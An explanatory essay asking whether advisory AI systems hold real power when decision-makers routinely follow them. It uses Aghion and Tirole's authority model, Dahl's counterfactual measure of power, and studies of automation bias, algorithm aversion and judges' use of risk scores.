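# Does AI that only gives advice gain power when people routinely follow it?

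## What would it mean for an adviser without authority to hold power, and how could one tell?

Many AI systems that affect people's lives have no authority to decide anything. They produce a score, recommendation, summary or answer, and a person with that authority makes the decision. Courts use such systems at bail hearings, welfare agencies use them on claims, hospitals use them on scans, and office workers consult chatbots before deciding what to do. Whether such a system has power depends partly on how people treat its advice and partly on which established meaning of "power" one uses.

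Suppose a judge at an American bail hearing must decide whether to release a man before his trial. Software has compared his age, criminal record and missed court dates with those of earlier defendants, and its one-page report puts him in the second-highest risk band and recommends detention. The judge has many cases that morning. She reads the report, asks his lawyer two questions and signs a detention order. The decision is formally hers, and she was free to release him. The software changed the outcome only if she would have released him without the report, and the court file doesn't record what she would have done.

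An advisory system is any system that gives advice of this kind to a person who has the formal right to decide. The advice comes in four forms. A score is a number or a band that someone must still turn into a decision, often using a cutoff that an agency set in advance. A recommendation names an action, such as detain, deny or operate. A summary condenses a file that the reader may never open, so much of its influence comes from what it leaves out, and the reader can still be convinced that she judged the case herself. A free-text answer, the usual output of a language model, can contain any of the other forms and can also supply the reasons that the person later gives for the decision.

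The form of the advice affects what an outsider can measure. Anyone with the records can check whether a decision matches a recommendation. A summary makes no recommendation, so measuring its effect requires comparing people who decide from the summary with people who decide from the full file.

### Formal and real authority

The judge is in much the same position as a manager who signs what her staff propose. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. Shareholders have formal authority over a board that they barely influence, and top executives often approve whatever projects the divisions send up. The gap comes from unequal information. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she has good reason not to if he knows far more than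 she does and their interests do not conflict too much.

Their model runs as follows. A superior and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from a set of at least three that look identical at the start. At least one of the projects would be very bad for each of them, so neither wants to pick blind. Her favourite project would bring her a profit B. His favourite would bring him some private benefit, such as perks or better career prospects, and would bring her on average only α × B, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how well his choices serve her. Both then investigate. She learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, he learns it with probability e, and a higher probability costs more effort. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite and can ignore him. If she does not and he does, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because α × B is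 better than nothing and better than a guess. Her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her own investigation.

The quantity (1 − E) × e in the middle is the share of cases that his proposal settles. If, to use invented numbers, she learns the facts in 10% of cases and he learns them in 90%, his proposal settles 81% of cases. With α at 0.8, she gets about 0.75 × B on average, before subtracting the cost of investigating. If she refused every proposal she could not check herself, she would get 0.1 × B. She therefore does better by approving proposals she cannot check, and the subordinate has real authority without any formal authority.

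The model also explains why a good adviser reduces checking. The superior gains (1 − αe) × B by informing herself, which is the difference between getting her favourite project and getting whatever the adviser would have proposed. With the numbers above, that gain is 0.28 × B, but it would be 0.6 × B if he found the answer only half the time. She gains less from checking when the adviser is informed more often or his interests are closer to hers.

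In the model, a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, so she learns less about each proposal and loses control over more of them. Urgency has the same effect because investigating a proposal delays its benefit. In the version with a deadline, a superior who trusts the subordinate enough approves without checking. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to approve if they wait for the documents before getting involved. They distinguish this loss of control from deliberate restraint, where a superior builds a reputation for intervening only on important matters. She chooses to give up her say on small matters, but on paper her approvals look the same as rubber stamps.

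The half of the theory about motivation mostly does not carry over to software, because a risk score has no career to advance and does not try harder when people overrule it less. The half about information carries over well. A reviewer who cannot easily find out whether the advice is good will approve it as long as she expects it to beat her own guess. For an AI system, α then stands for how well the designers' objective and the system's data fit the reviewer's purpose. The reviewer is in a worse position than the superior in the theory, who knows α. A caseworker has to estimate it, and if she follows the advice every time, she has few chances to learn whether her estimate is right.

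Even when the superior is ignorant, her formal right still has some value. In a footnote, the paper sketches a variant in which one project would harm her. She cannot choose well herself, but she can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that his proposal is not the harmful one.

### Dahl's counterfactual test

"Effective control" is still vague, and the usual way to make it precise comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he suggested that A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He asked the reader to imagine a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. Every driver complies, but the man has no power because they would have kept right anyway. Drivers comply just as fully with a policeman who sends them off their normal route, but he does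 have power because they would not otherwise have gone that way.

Dahl turned this into a number, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does something if A intervenes and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. In his example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at 1%, so M is 0 and the request has no power. A threat to fail him raises the chance to 99%, so M is 0.98. For the bail hearing, p₁ is the probability that the judge detains this man when the report recommends detention, and p₂ is the probability that she detains him when there is no report. If both are 0.9, the software has no power over her in this case, even if she seems to follow it faithfully.

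Dahl held that A has power over B only if A's action comes before B's response. He illustrated this with a company whose president announces policies that the top officials at once obey. An investigator then discovers that the head of the sales department had already proposed every one of them to the president. Anyone who looked only at the announcements and the obedience would have wrongly named the president as the person with power. Likewise, an investigator studying an AI adviser needs to know whether the official formed a view before or after seeing the advice.

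M also does not depend on what A intends. It can even be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, and the boy reliably goes swimming instead. A system without any aims can therefore have a high M, so an investigator can measure M without settling whether machines have minds.

Dahl would not have applied his definition to a risk score, because he restricted power to relations among people, which he thought was enough to handle. On a strict reading, A, the party that holds power, must be the vendor or the agency instead. People who hold that power belongs to a system's makers and deployers would make that substitution anyway. The subtraction is the same whether A is the score or one of these organizations.

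Other definitions of power would lead to a different conclusion from the same facts. *Studying Power*, on the website Who Rules America?, presents Dahl's idea alongside an older one from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the chance of realising one's own will even against the resistance of others. An adviser without authority lacks power in this sense because it cannot overrule a judge who rejects its advice, and it is doubtful that the software has a will at all. Dahl's definition is more useful here because it depends only on outcomes. But someone who says that a merely advisory system "has no power" may well be using Weber's definition, and may be right in that sense.

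M also doesn't settle which of two advisers is more powerful. An adviser that changes one decision in twenty across a million cases changes 50,000 decisions, while one that changes nine in ten across a thousand cases changes 900. Dahl saw no satisfactory way to combine the size of an effect, the number of people affected and the range of matters affected into one scale. He thought the researcher had to say which cases were comparable and why.

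### Does control stay with people?

The main dispute over AI advice concerns a different distinction, between what a system can do and what people let it do. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates an AI system's capability from its power, which it defines as "the ability to modify one's environment". Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. On their reading, people worry that growing capability will lead to growing power, and that growing power will lead to a loss of control. One could try to prevent the second step by giving powerful systems the right goals, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue for preventing the first, by making sure that capable systems do not acquire much power.

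Narayanan and Kapoor's tools for controlling AI come largely from ordinary engineering. Auditors test systems before and during use, and monitors call in a human when a system behaves in ways its operators don't expect. Circuit breakers stop a system that crosses a preset limit, and the "least privilege" rule from computer security gives each component access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks for AI and supervising the results to become a growing share of human work, mostly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be commercially worthwhile. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the systems, so improving a system's design can't remove them. On this reasoning, an advisory system looks nearly ideal, because it can be as capable as you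 like without having any privileges.

The reply is that advice nobody resists amounts to control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give this some support, since they have little faith in schemes where a human approves every AI decision. They write that such schemes lose most of the benefit of automation, so the human either ends up approving decisions without scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor. They do not think this defeats their position, because case-by-case approval is only one form of oversight, and one they consider extreme. However, most advisory systems rely on that form.

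Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that this is true almost by construction, because every improvement in the machine then counts as an improvement in the human who uses it. Its example is chess, where for some years a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer, until around 2013, when the human stopped contributing anything. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a chess player can now hardly do better than defer, but they attribute this to the machine's speed and expect few other tasks to be like chess. The paper counters with protein structure prediction, where speed was not the obstacle and software still went far past the level at which humans had plateaued. The paper is weaker on present practice. It expresses little doubt that large businesses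 discuss decisions with AI and possibly defer to it, but it gives no data to support this.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and describe certain advanced systems as "de facto centers of power", a fourth kind of social actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. This is a functional description of how such systems affect information, coordination and the distribution of resources, and it implies nothing about consciousness or personhood. Many of their examples, though, are systems that determine loan approvals or execute trades with minimal human involvement, and they call their argument largely conceptual. The paper leaves open how much a system influences a decision that a person must still approve.

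The hardest case for the optimists comes from their own side. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as predicting in an interview that some chief executives will leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI, and objects to calling this normal. This scenario matters to the question of power because the executive would keep every formal right she has now, while the AI's advice would settle nearly everything. One commenter added that this need not involve a single general intelligence, because an executive could hand different decisions to many narrow tools.

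Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics partly because they look mainly at the organisation, which can audit the system, move the cutoff or cancel the contract, while their critics look at the individual case, where the advice may be all that counts. Both descriptions can fit the same agency. If its staff approve every recommendation but its auditors regularly find faults and get them corrected, the agency has kept real authority over the system, while its staff have lost authority over the cases. If the audits never lead to a change either, the agency's control is only formal at both levels. The claim that people keep control therefore needs evidence that somebody exercises it.

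The debate also gives persuasion more attention than this question needs. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model follows advice because it serves her, so she does not need persuading. The debate concerns persuading people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do this meaningfully better than trained humans, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts that among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will.

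Still, the phrase "control in all but name" claims too much as it stands. Nobody resists the man on Dahl's street corner. Staff would offer no resistance whether the advice determined what the office did or only repeated what they already thought.

### Why a follow rate proves little

Agencies and vendors tend to have one number available, the follow rate, which is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. The remainder is the override rate. Neither measures what people would have done alone. The switch rate is more informative. It is the share of cases in which the person adopted the advice, out of those in which their own judgement differed from it. A person who adopts advice they would not have acted on alone is deferring, whether the cause is a heavy caseload, fear of blame or something else.

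Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases using a system that recommends yes or no. In each office, the staff override the system 50 times, and only when they disagree with it. In office A, the staff would have disagreed with the system in 70 cases if they had decided alone, so they gave way in 20. In office B, they would have disagreed in 400 cases, so they gave way in 350.

| | Office A | Office B |
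|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staff alone would have disagreed | 70 | 400 |
| Staff gave way | 20 | 350 |
| Staff overrode the advice | 50 | 50 |
| Follow rate | 95% | 95% |
| Switch rate | 29% | 88% |
| Chance of a match without advice | 93% | 60% |
| Dahl's M | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The follow rate is 95% in both offices. In office A the system changed 20 decisions, and an observer might fairly call it a second opinion. In office B it changed 350, more than a third of the office's decisions. In the last row, the response is a decision that matches the advice, and the figure is the difference between how often that response occurs with the advice and how often it would have occurred without it.

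A low follow rate is also weak evidence that staff decide independently. If staff in an office would have disagreed with the system in 500 of 1,000 cases and gave way in 100 of those, the follow rate is only 60%, but the system changed 100 decisions, five times as many as in office A. Bail judges often depart from the risk scores they are given, but that alone does not show that the scores have no influence on them. The switch rate can also mislead on its own. If staff disagree in ten of 1,000 cases and give way in nine, the switch rate is 90%, but the system has changed only nine decisions. The share of decisions changed is the disagreement rate multiplied by the switch rate, so one needs both.

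Dahl met the same problem in the United States Senate. He and two colleagues had ranked 34 senators by influence, using roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954 and treating senators as influential if their side tended to win. He noticed that a senator who held no views and simply voted the way they expected the majority to vote would rank at the top, and he called this the problem of the chameleon. A system trained on an office's own past decisions can be a chameleon in this sense. Its advice predicts what the staff would do anyway, so its follow rate approaches 100% but its M is close to zero.

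Aghion and Tirole also warn that counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate can mislead. A subordinate does not make a proposal he knows will be rejected, so he may rarely be overruled because he is cautious rather than because he is influential. Software does not hold back advice out of caution, but its owners may make it give less, for example by raising an alarm threshold after clients complain of too many alarms.

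After staff have used a system for some years, it may influence even their unaided opinions, because they have learned which cases tend to score high. An investigator who then measures how often staff disagree with the system's scores will find little disagreement and conclude that the system changes little, missing the part of its effect that is already in the staff's opinions.

### Measures that get closer to the counterfactual

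In an experiment the simplest remedy is to ask people for their own judgement first, then show them the advice, then ask again. Where the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a caseworker first puts the risk to a child at 30%, the system then gives 70%, and she settles on 60%. She has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the advice, so her weight on advice is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she split the difference, and 1 means she adopted it. A negative weight means she moved away from it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, and when the two are close, small fluctuations in her final answer can change it greatly. For example, a first estimate of 68%, advice of 70% and a final answer of 72% give a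 weight of 2.

The switch rate is the equivalent measure for yes-or-no decisions. Both measures require people to write down a first answer, which changes the situation. Some people will stick to what they have written, and others would have revised it on a second look even without advice. A comparison group that gets a second look but no advice shows how often people revise on their own. It doesn't correct for people sticking to their first answers, so such results may not carry over to workplaces where the advice is on the screen from the start.

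Records from real offices can also be used to estimate a label's effect, because many agencies convert a score into a label at a fixed cutoff. Suppose the label "high risk" begins at 60 on a scale of 100. People who score 59 and people who score 60 are nearly alike, so if officials detain 40% of the first group and 58% of the second, the jump of 18 percentage points is a fair estimate of the label's effect. It is close to Dahl's M for cases near the cutoff. The estimate holds only for those cases, and a clear-cut case at 95 might have ended the same way without the label. The estimate also fails if somebody can push a case over the cutoff, say by re-entering an answer, or if the cutoff also triggers something else, such as a mandatory second review. If officials see the score along with the label, the jump misses any influence the score has on its own.

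A natural experiment uses a time when the advice changed but the cases did not, such as when an agency replaces its formula, a system goes down for a week, or one region gets the software a year before its neighbour. Suppose that approvals rise from 50% to 62% in a region with a new version of the software and from 50% to 53% in a similar region without it. The estimated effect of the new version is the difference between the two rises, or 9 percentage points, if approvals in the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Dahl set a similar condition in his example of Jones and the book, where nothing else relevant in the student's surroundings was to change. In practice, new software often arrives with training sessions and new rules, and the comparison then measures their combined effect rather than the effect of the advice alone. If the agency allows it, random assignment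 avoids this problem by having the system show its advice in some randomly chosen cases and withhold it in others.

Dahl expected that researchers would rarely have the data his definition requires. He kept the definition because they could use it to identify how each substitute measure fell short. A follow rate omits p₂, the probability that people would have done the same thing without the advice. A cutoff design provides p₂, but only for cases near the cutoff.

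### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

None of these measures shows whether the influence does any good. It can be sensible to defer to a better-informed adviser, and a system with a great deal of power over an office can improve its decisions. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other available evidence warrants, leads people to follow wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject algorithmic advice that would have improved the decision. A single rate of agreement mixes the two, and efforts to reduce one can easily make the other worse.

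Suppose that in Office B's 400 cases of disagreement, the system was right in 320 and the staff in 80. Suppose also that the staff gave way in 290 of the 320 and in 60 of the 80, for a total of 350 concessions and 50 overrides. They rejected right advice 30 times and followed wrong advice 60 times, for 90 errors. They would have made 320 errors working alone and 80 if they had followed the system blindly. The advice greatly reduced the office's errors, but human review added 10, because only 20 of the 50 overrides were correct. Under other assumptions, all 50 overrides could have been correct, and the review would have been worth having.

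The staff in this example show some discernment, because they gave way in 91% of the cases where the system was right and in 75% of those where it was wrong. That gap is the useful measure of a human reviewer, because if the two percentages were equal, the overrides would be no better than random at catching bad advice.

Calculating it requires knowing who was right, and often nobody does. If the judge detains the man with the high score, the man cannot miss his court date, so nobody can learn whether he would have. Office B's staff and the system may also have both been wrong in some of the 600 cases where they agreed, so their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

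## Why do people follow automated advice, and when do they reject it?

In a laboratory, unlike at a bail hearing, researchers know the right answer and can deliberately give wrong advice to see who follows it. In an early experiment, Mosier and colleagues (1992) put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The difference gives the automated checklist a Dahl's M of 0.5 over this decision, relative to the traditional one.

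Shutting down the wrong engine is an error of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice despite available evidence against it. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A pilot using autopilot might miss a slow loss of altitude that the altimeter shows. Omission errors are harder to find in an office's records because the file contains no advice that anyone followed. If a caseworker opens only the files that the software flags, the software's output also determines what happens to the others, and the records show no disagreement about them.

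Either error counts as automation bias only if the person could reasonably have found the contrary evidence. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when all the instruments agree with it has made a mistake, but not because of bias. Jovchevski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to workload. They don't call an operator's approvals automation bias if she has far too many cases to check, so the fault falls on whoever set the workload.

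### What makes people follow

One long-standing explanation is that people tend to put as little thought into a decision as they can, and following a recommendation saves them from searching through the evidence. On this account, a person can follow a system faithfully without thinking highly of it. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and committing errors of commission.

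If effort matters, people should also follow advice more often when disagreeing creates extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who each checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control where the errors fell. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to find and enter the correct one.

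The people with the extra task marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI and its risks, cites the experiment as evidence that people correct AI less when correcting takes effort. The experiment does support this, but Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak, and it didn't lower overall accuracy in this task.

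Two other results from the experiment suggest that laziness alone doesn't explain why people accept wrong suggestions. Half the participants were offered a bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference, though the bonus was only £0.75. The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Many probably accepted those suggestions because they couldn't tell anything was wrong. Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes without them.

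In workplaces, disagreeing with a system can be much harder than typing in a number. Jovchevski and colleagues point to employers who require a long written justification for each departure from a system's recommendation and none for following it. Staff may then stop challenging the system even when they have good reasons to, and fear of blame can have the same effect.

People sometimes abandon a judgement they have already made, which other researchers attribute to the belief that the system knows better. Saving effort cannot explain this, because these people have already done the work of judging. In a game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner after studying the partner's earlier choices. Among those who had concluded that the partner was very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did when advice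 labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

Beck and colleagues also found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. They measured attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, which only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants took. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall even though they rejected more correct figures. However, four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. If the system had erred only once in a hundred cases, the sceptics could easily have been the less accurate group, because they rejected more correct figures.

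Long experience with a reliable system can affect people in much the same way as a high opinion of it. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a superior gains less from checking as her subordinate becomes better informed. Suppose a reviewer handles 20 cases a day with a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases. She will encounter an error every ten working weeks on average, with no warning of which day it will come.

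A few good results are probably not enough to create this habit. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this had no effect on how participants treated the next seven. Participants had to spot the early errors for themselves, so some may have missed them.

Time pressure is a plausible cause too, but the evidence for it is mixed. In an experiment with 28 pathology experts, Rosbach and colleagues (2025) found that time pressure did not make them more likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong AI advice. But when they did follow wrong advice, their estimates suffered more under time pressure. Time pressure may therefore make people move further towards the advice without making more of them follow it.

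### What makes people reject

Wrongly rejecting automated advice can do as much harm as wrongly following it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. An automated system had misidentified the aircraft, and established practice favoured its automated settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, contrast such cases with the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

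Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human judgement, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) summarises research that found stronger aversion for subjective tasks that people think require human insight.

Logg and colleagues (2019) found an apparently opposite effect, which they called algorithm appreciation. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), they found that people were more likely to follow identical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues compared two sources of the same advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues studied how people respond after watching an algorithm fail. Someone may well prefer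 a machine's estimate to a stranger's until they see the machine make a mistake.

How much trust people lose when an automated aid makes an error depends on how they understand the error. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) told participants that an aid had made twice as many errors as they had, but explaining why the aid might err still increased their trust in it. An agency that explains its software's mistakes to its staff might therefore make them more willing to follow the software's advice.

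Experts are generally more likely to reject automated advice in their subject, as both Logg and colleagues and later reviewers found. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found a matching pattern for automation bias. Of the studies it covers that found this bias, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three had experts do something close to their real work, and the bias was much weaker. The four studies that found no automation bias all used experts on familiar tasks. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so experiments with them probably overstate how readily professionals defer to automated advice in their own field. Those experiments may be a better guide to professionals who have stopped treating a routine task as their own.

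### Experience with AI, and the cadets

Horowitz and Kahn studied familiarity with AI rather than with the task. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten timed rounds. In most rounds, participants answered, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

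They also scored each participant's background in AI, based on knowledge, familiarity and experience. In rounds with AI advice, people with the least background changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On their account, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people with real knowledge come closest to trusting it the right amount.

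The numbers support only part of that interpretation. They include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they show that people with the most background changed their answers less often, but not whether they chose more wisely. They also include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so they understate how often people switched when the advice differed. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the group at the top of the scale was small.

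Other conditions had small effects in the expected directions. In rounds with AI advice, harder pictures and shorter time limits raised the rate of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by just under 2 points. Each practice round a person got right lowered the rate by about 1 point, which suggests that people who are confident in their own ability defer less, whether or not the advice is good.

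Kahn and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the answer against a printed guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These rounds include those in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, their statistical model estimates 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

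Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education and training in AI explain the gap, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less use for advice. The gap persisted when the researchers controlled for practice scores, so skill may not be the whole explanation. Only 45% of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and the two groups were studied three years apart, a period in which chatbots became familiar to many people.

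The cadets also responded more sensibly than the comparison group to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it had not. The comparison group's figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half the rounds, so 45% would mean that participants rejected nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The 45% probably includes many rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

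### Which error costs more?

The two tendencies partly cancel out in the average, so it helps to look at how well people perform with advice overall. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

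The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI judged better alone. Where people did, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI did, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. In identifying fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate, so people would have done better to accept every AI verdict. For pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone scored 81% and the combination scored 90%.

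Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, human checks work worst when people have the strongest reason to follow the system. The people who checked the hotel reviews overrode the AI too often, including when it was right, and still followed it in some cases where it was wrong.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants, in at least some conditions, whether the answers were right. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice. When participants received both this feedback and an explanation of the AI's reasoning, people working with the AI tended to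 outperform the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero. When they received explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain this. But the result makes sense, because people can't learn when an adviser is reliable without finding out how its advice turned out.

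### Agreement with the reasons

All of these tasks had right answers. People also ask AI for advice on questions that have none, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children, and there they may judge an adviser by its reasons as well as its conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied reasons and conclusions separately in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured and justified it by those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option; it might, for example, tell a devoted parent to take the promotion because the money would help the children.

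When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that matched their concerns but not their likely decision 40% of the time. They picked the adviser that matched both 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29%. People apparently like to hear the other side from someone who shares their concerns. This adviser also has the most opportunity to change a decision, since it recommends something other than what the person's values suggest. Park and colleagues did not test whether anyone followed the advice, and the questionnaire may not have predicted what each person would actually have chosen.

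The preference disappeared when participants considered giving the advisers new tasks, such as answering a hostile public comment or screening job applicants. Participants could now refuse all three advisers, and they did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about who could draft a message for them to review, and 38% of choices about who could act on their behalf. The choices about consulting and acting concerned the same six tasks, so the difference between 12% and 38% reflects reluctance to hand over authority. Participants were much more willing to let an adviser influence them than to let it decide for them. A system that only advises therefore avoids most of that resistance, no matter how much its advice determines what people decide.

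### Is it wrong to defer to a system that is usually right?

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who follow advice without looking at the contrary evidence from people who look at it and follow the advice anyway. They consider the first group negligent when the stakes are high. They are more interested in the second group, because these people checked the evidence and still treated the system's judgement as more authoritative than their own.

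Their objection is partly about autonomy. A radiologist who is confident that a growth looks dangerous, but sends the patient home because the software classifies it as benign, acts against her own belief. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument fails if she is unsure and has concluded, on reflection, that the software is more reliable than she is. They add that if her employer treats the software's output as the standard and her disagreement as an exception she must defend, she may stop seeing herself as entitled to decide.

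Deferring to a better judge can be rational. Suppose the system is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and the reviewer in 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. In every 100 cases, they would disagree on average in 23, and the system would be right in 19 of those. So when they disagree, the system is almost five times as likely to be right as the reviewer. Her feeling that the system has made a mistake doesn't change these odds, because she has that feeling every time they disagree.

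Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on tasks they cannot check, but they deny that low confidence in oneself is always enough to justify it. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he is not confident. The software labels the applicant high risk. The officer knows that its data contain too few people with this kind of income, but he defers anyway because it has usually been right. A defender of rational deference should agree that he was wrong to ignore this specific reason for doubt, since the software's accuracy was never measured on applicants like this one. Both sides can therefore agree that people should follow the better judge unless they know something about the case that its record does not cover.

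Experiments tend to make deference look less reasonable than this rule implies. Horowitz and Kahn's advisers were wrong about half the time, as were the suggestions that Beck and colleagues wrote. A participant who trusts this advice as much as she should trust the software she uses at work will look biased.

The moral objection of Jovchevski and colleagues is harder to answer with a track record. They argue that where a decision can gravely harm someone, the person who makes it owes a justification based on the facts of that case. That the system is usually right is a fact about the system, not the case. They consider a wrong decision by a deferring human more troubling than the same decision by a machine with explicit authority to make it, because the human was there to exercise judgement. But a man who stays in jail because a judge overrode a correct score has at least as strong a complaint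 as one who stays there because a judge followed a wrong score, however carefully the first judge reasoned. The duty to judge for oneself seems strongest where the decision depends on values as well as on a prediction, because accuracy figures don't measure whether the system weighs those values properly.

Even when deferring is rational, it can weaken a person's judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues warn that people who constantly rely on a system lose practice in weighing evidence and spotting errors. If the reviewer's accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, the system will be right in 89% of their disagreements instead of 83%. She then has more reason to defer in each case, but she is less able to notice if the system's accuracy starts to fall.

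## How far do judges follow risk scores?

Judges are probably hard to influence, because they have formal authority, a duty to decide each case themselves, and far more knowledge of their work than the online workers in most laboratory studies have of theirs. American courts have used risk scores for years, and their records let researchers measure the effect. In Kentucky, a new recommendation changed about 15% of the bail decisions it covered. In Pennsylvania, judges almost completely ignored a sentencing tool. Judges reject much of the advice wherever researchers have looked. In the court with the most detailed evidence, most judges predict worse than the tool when they reject its advice.

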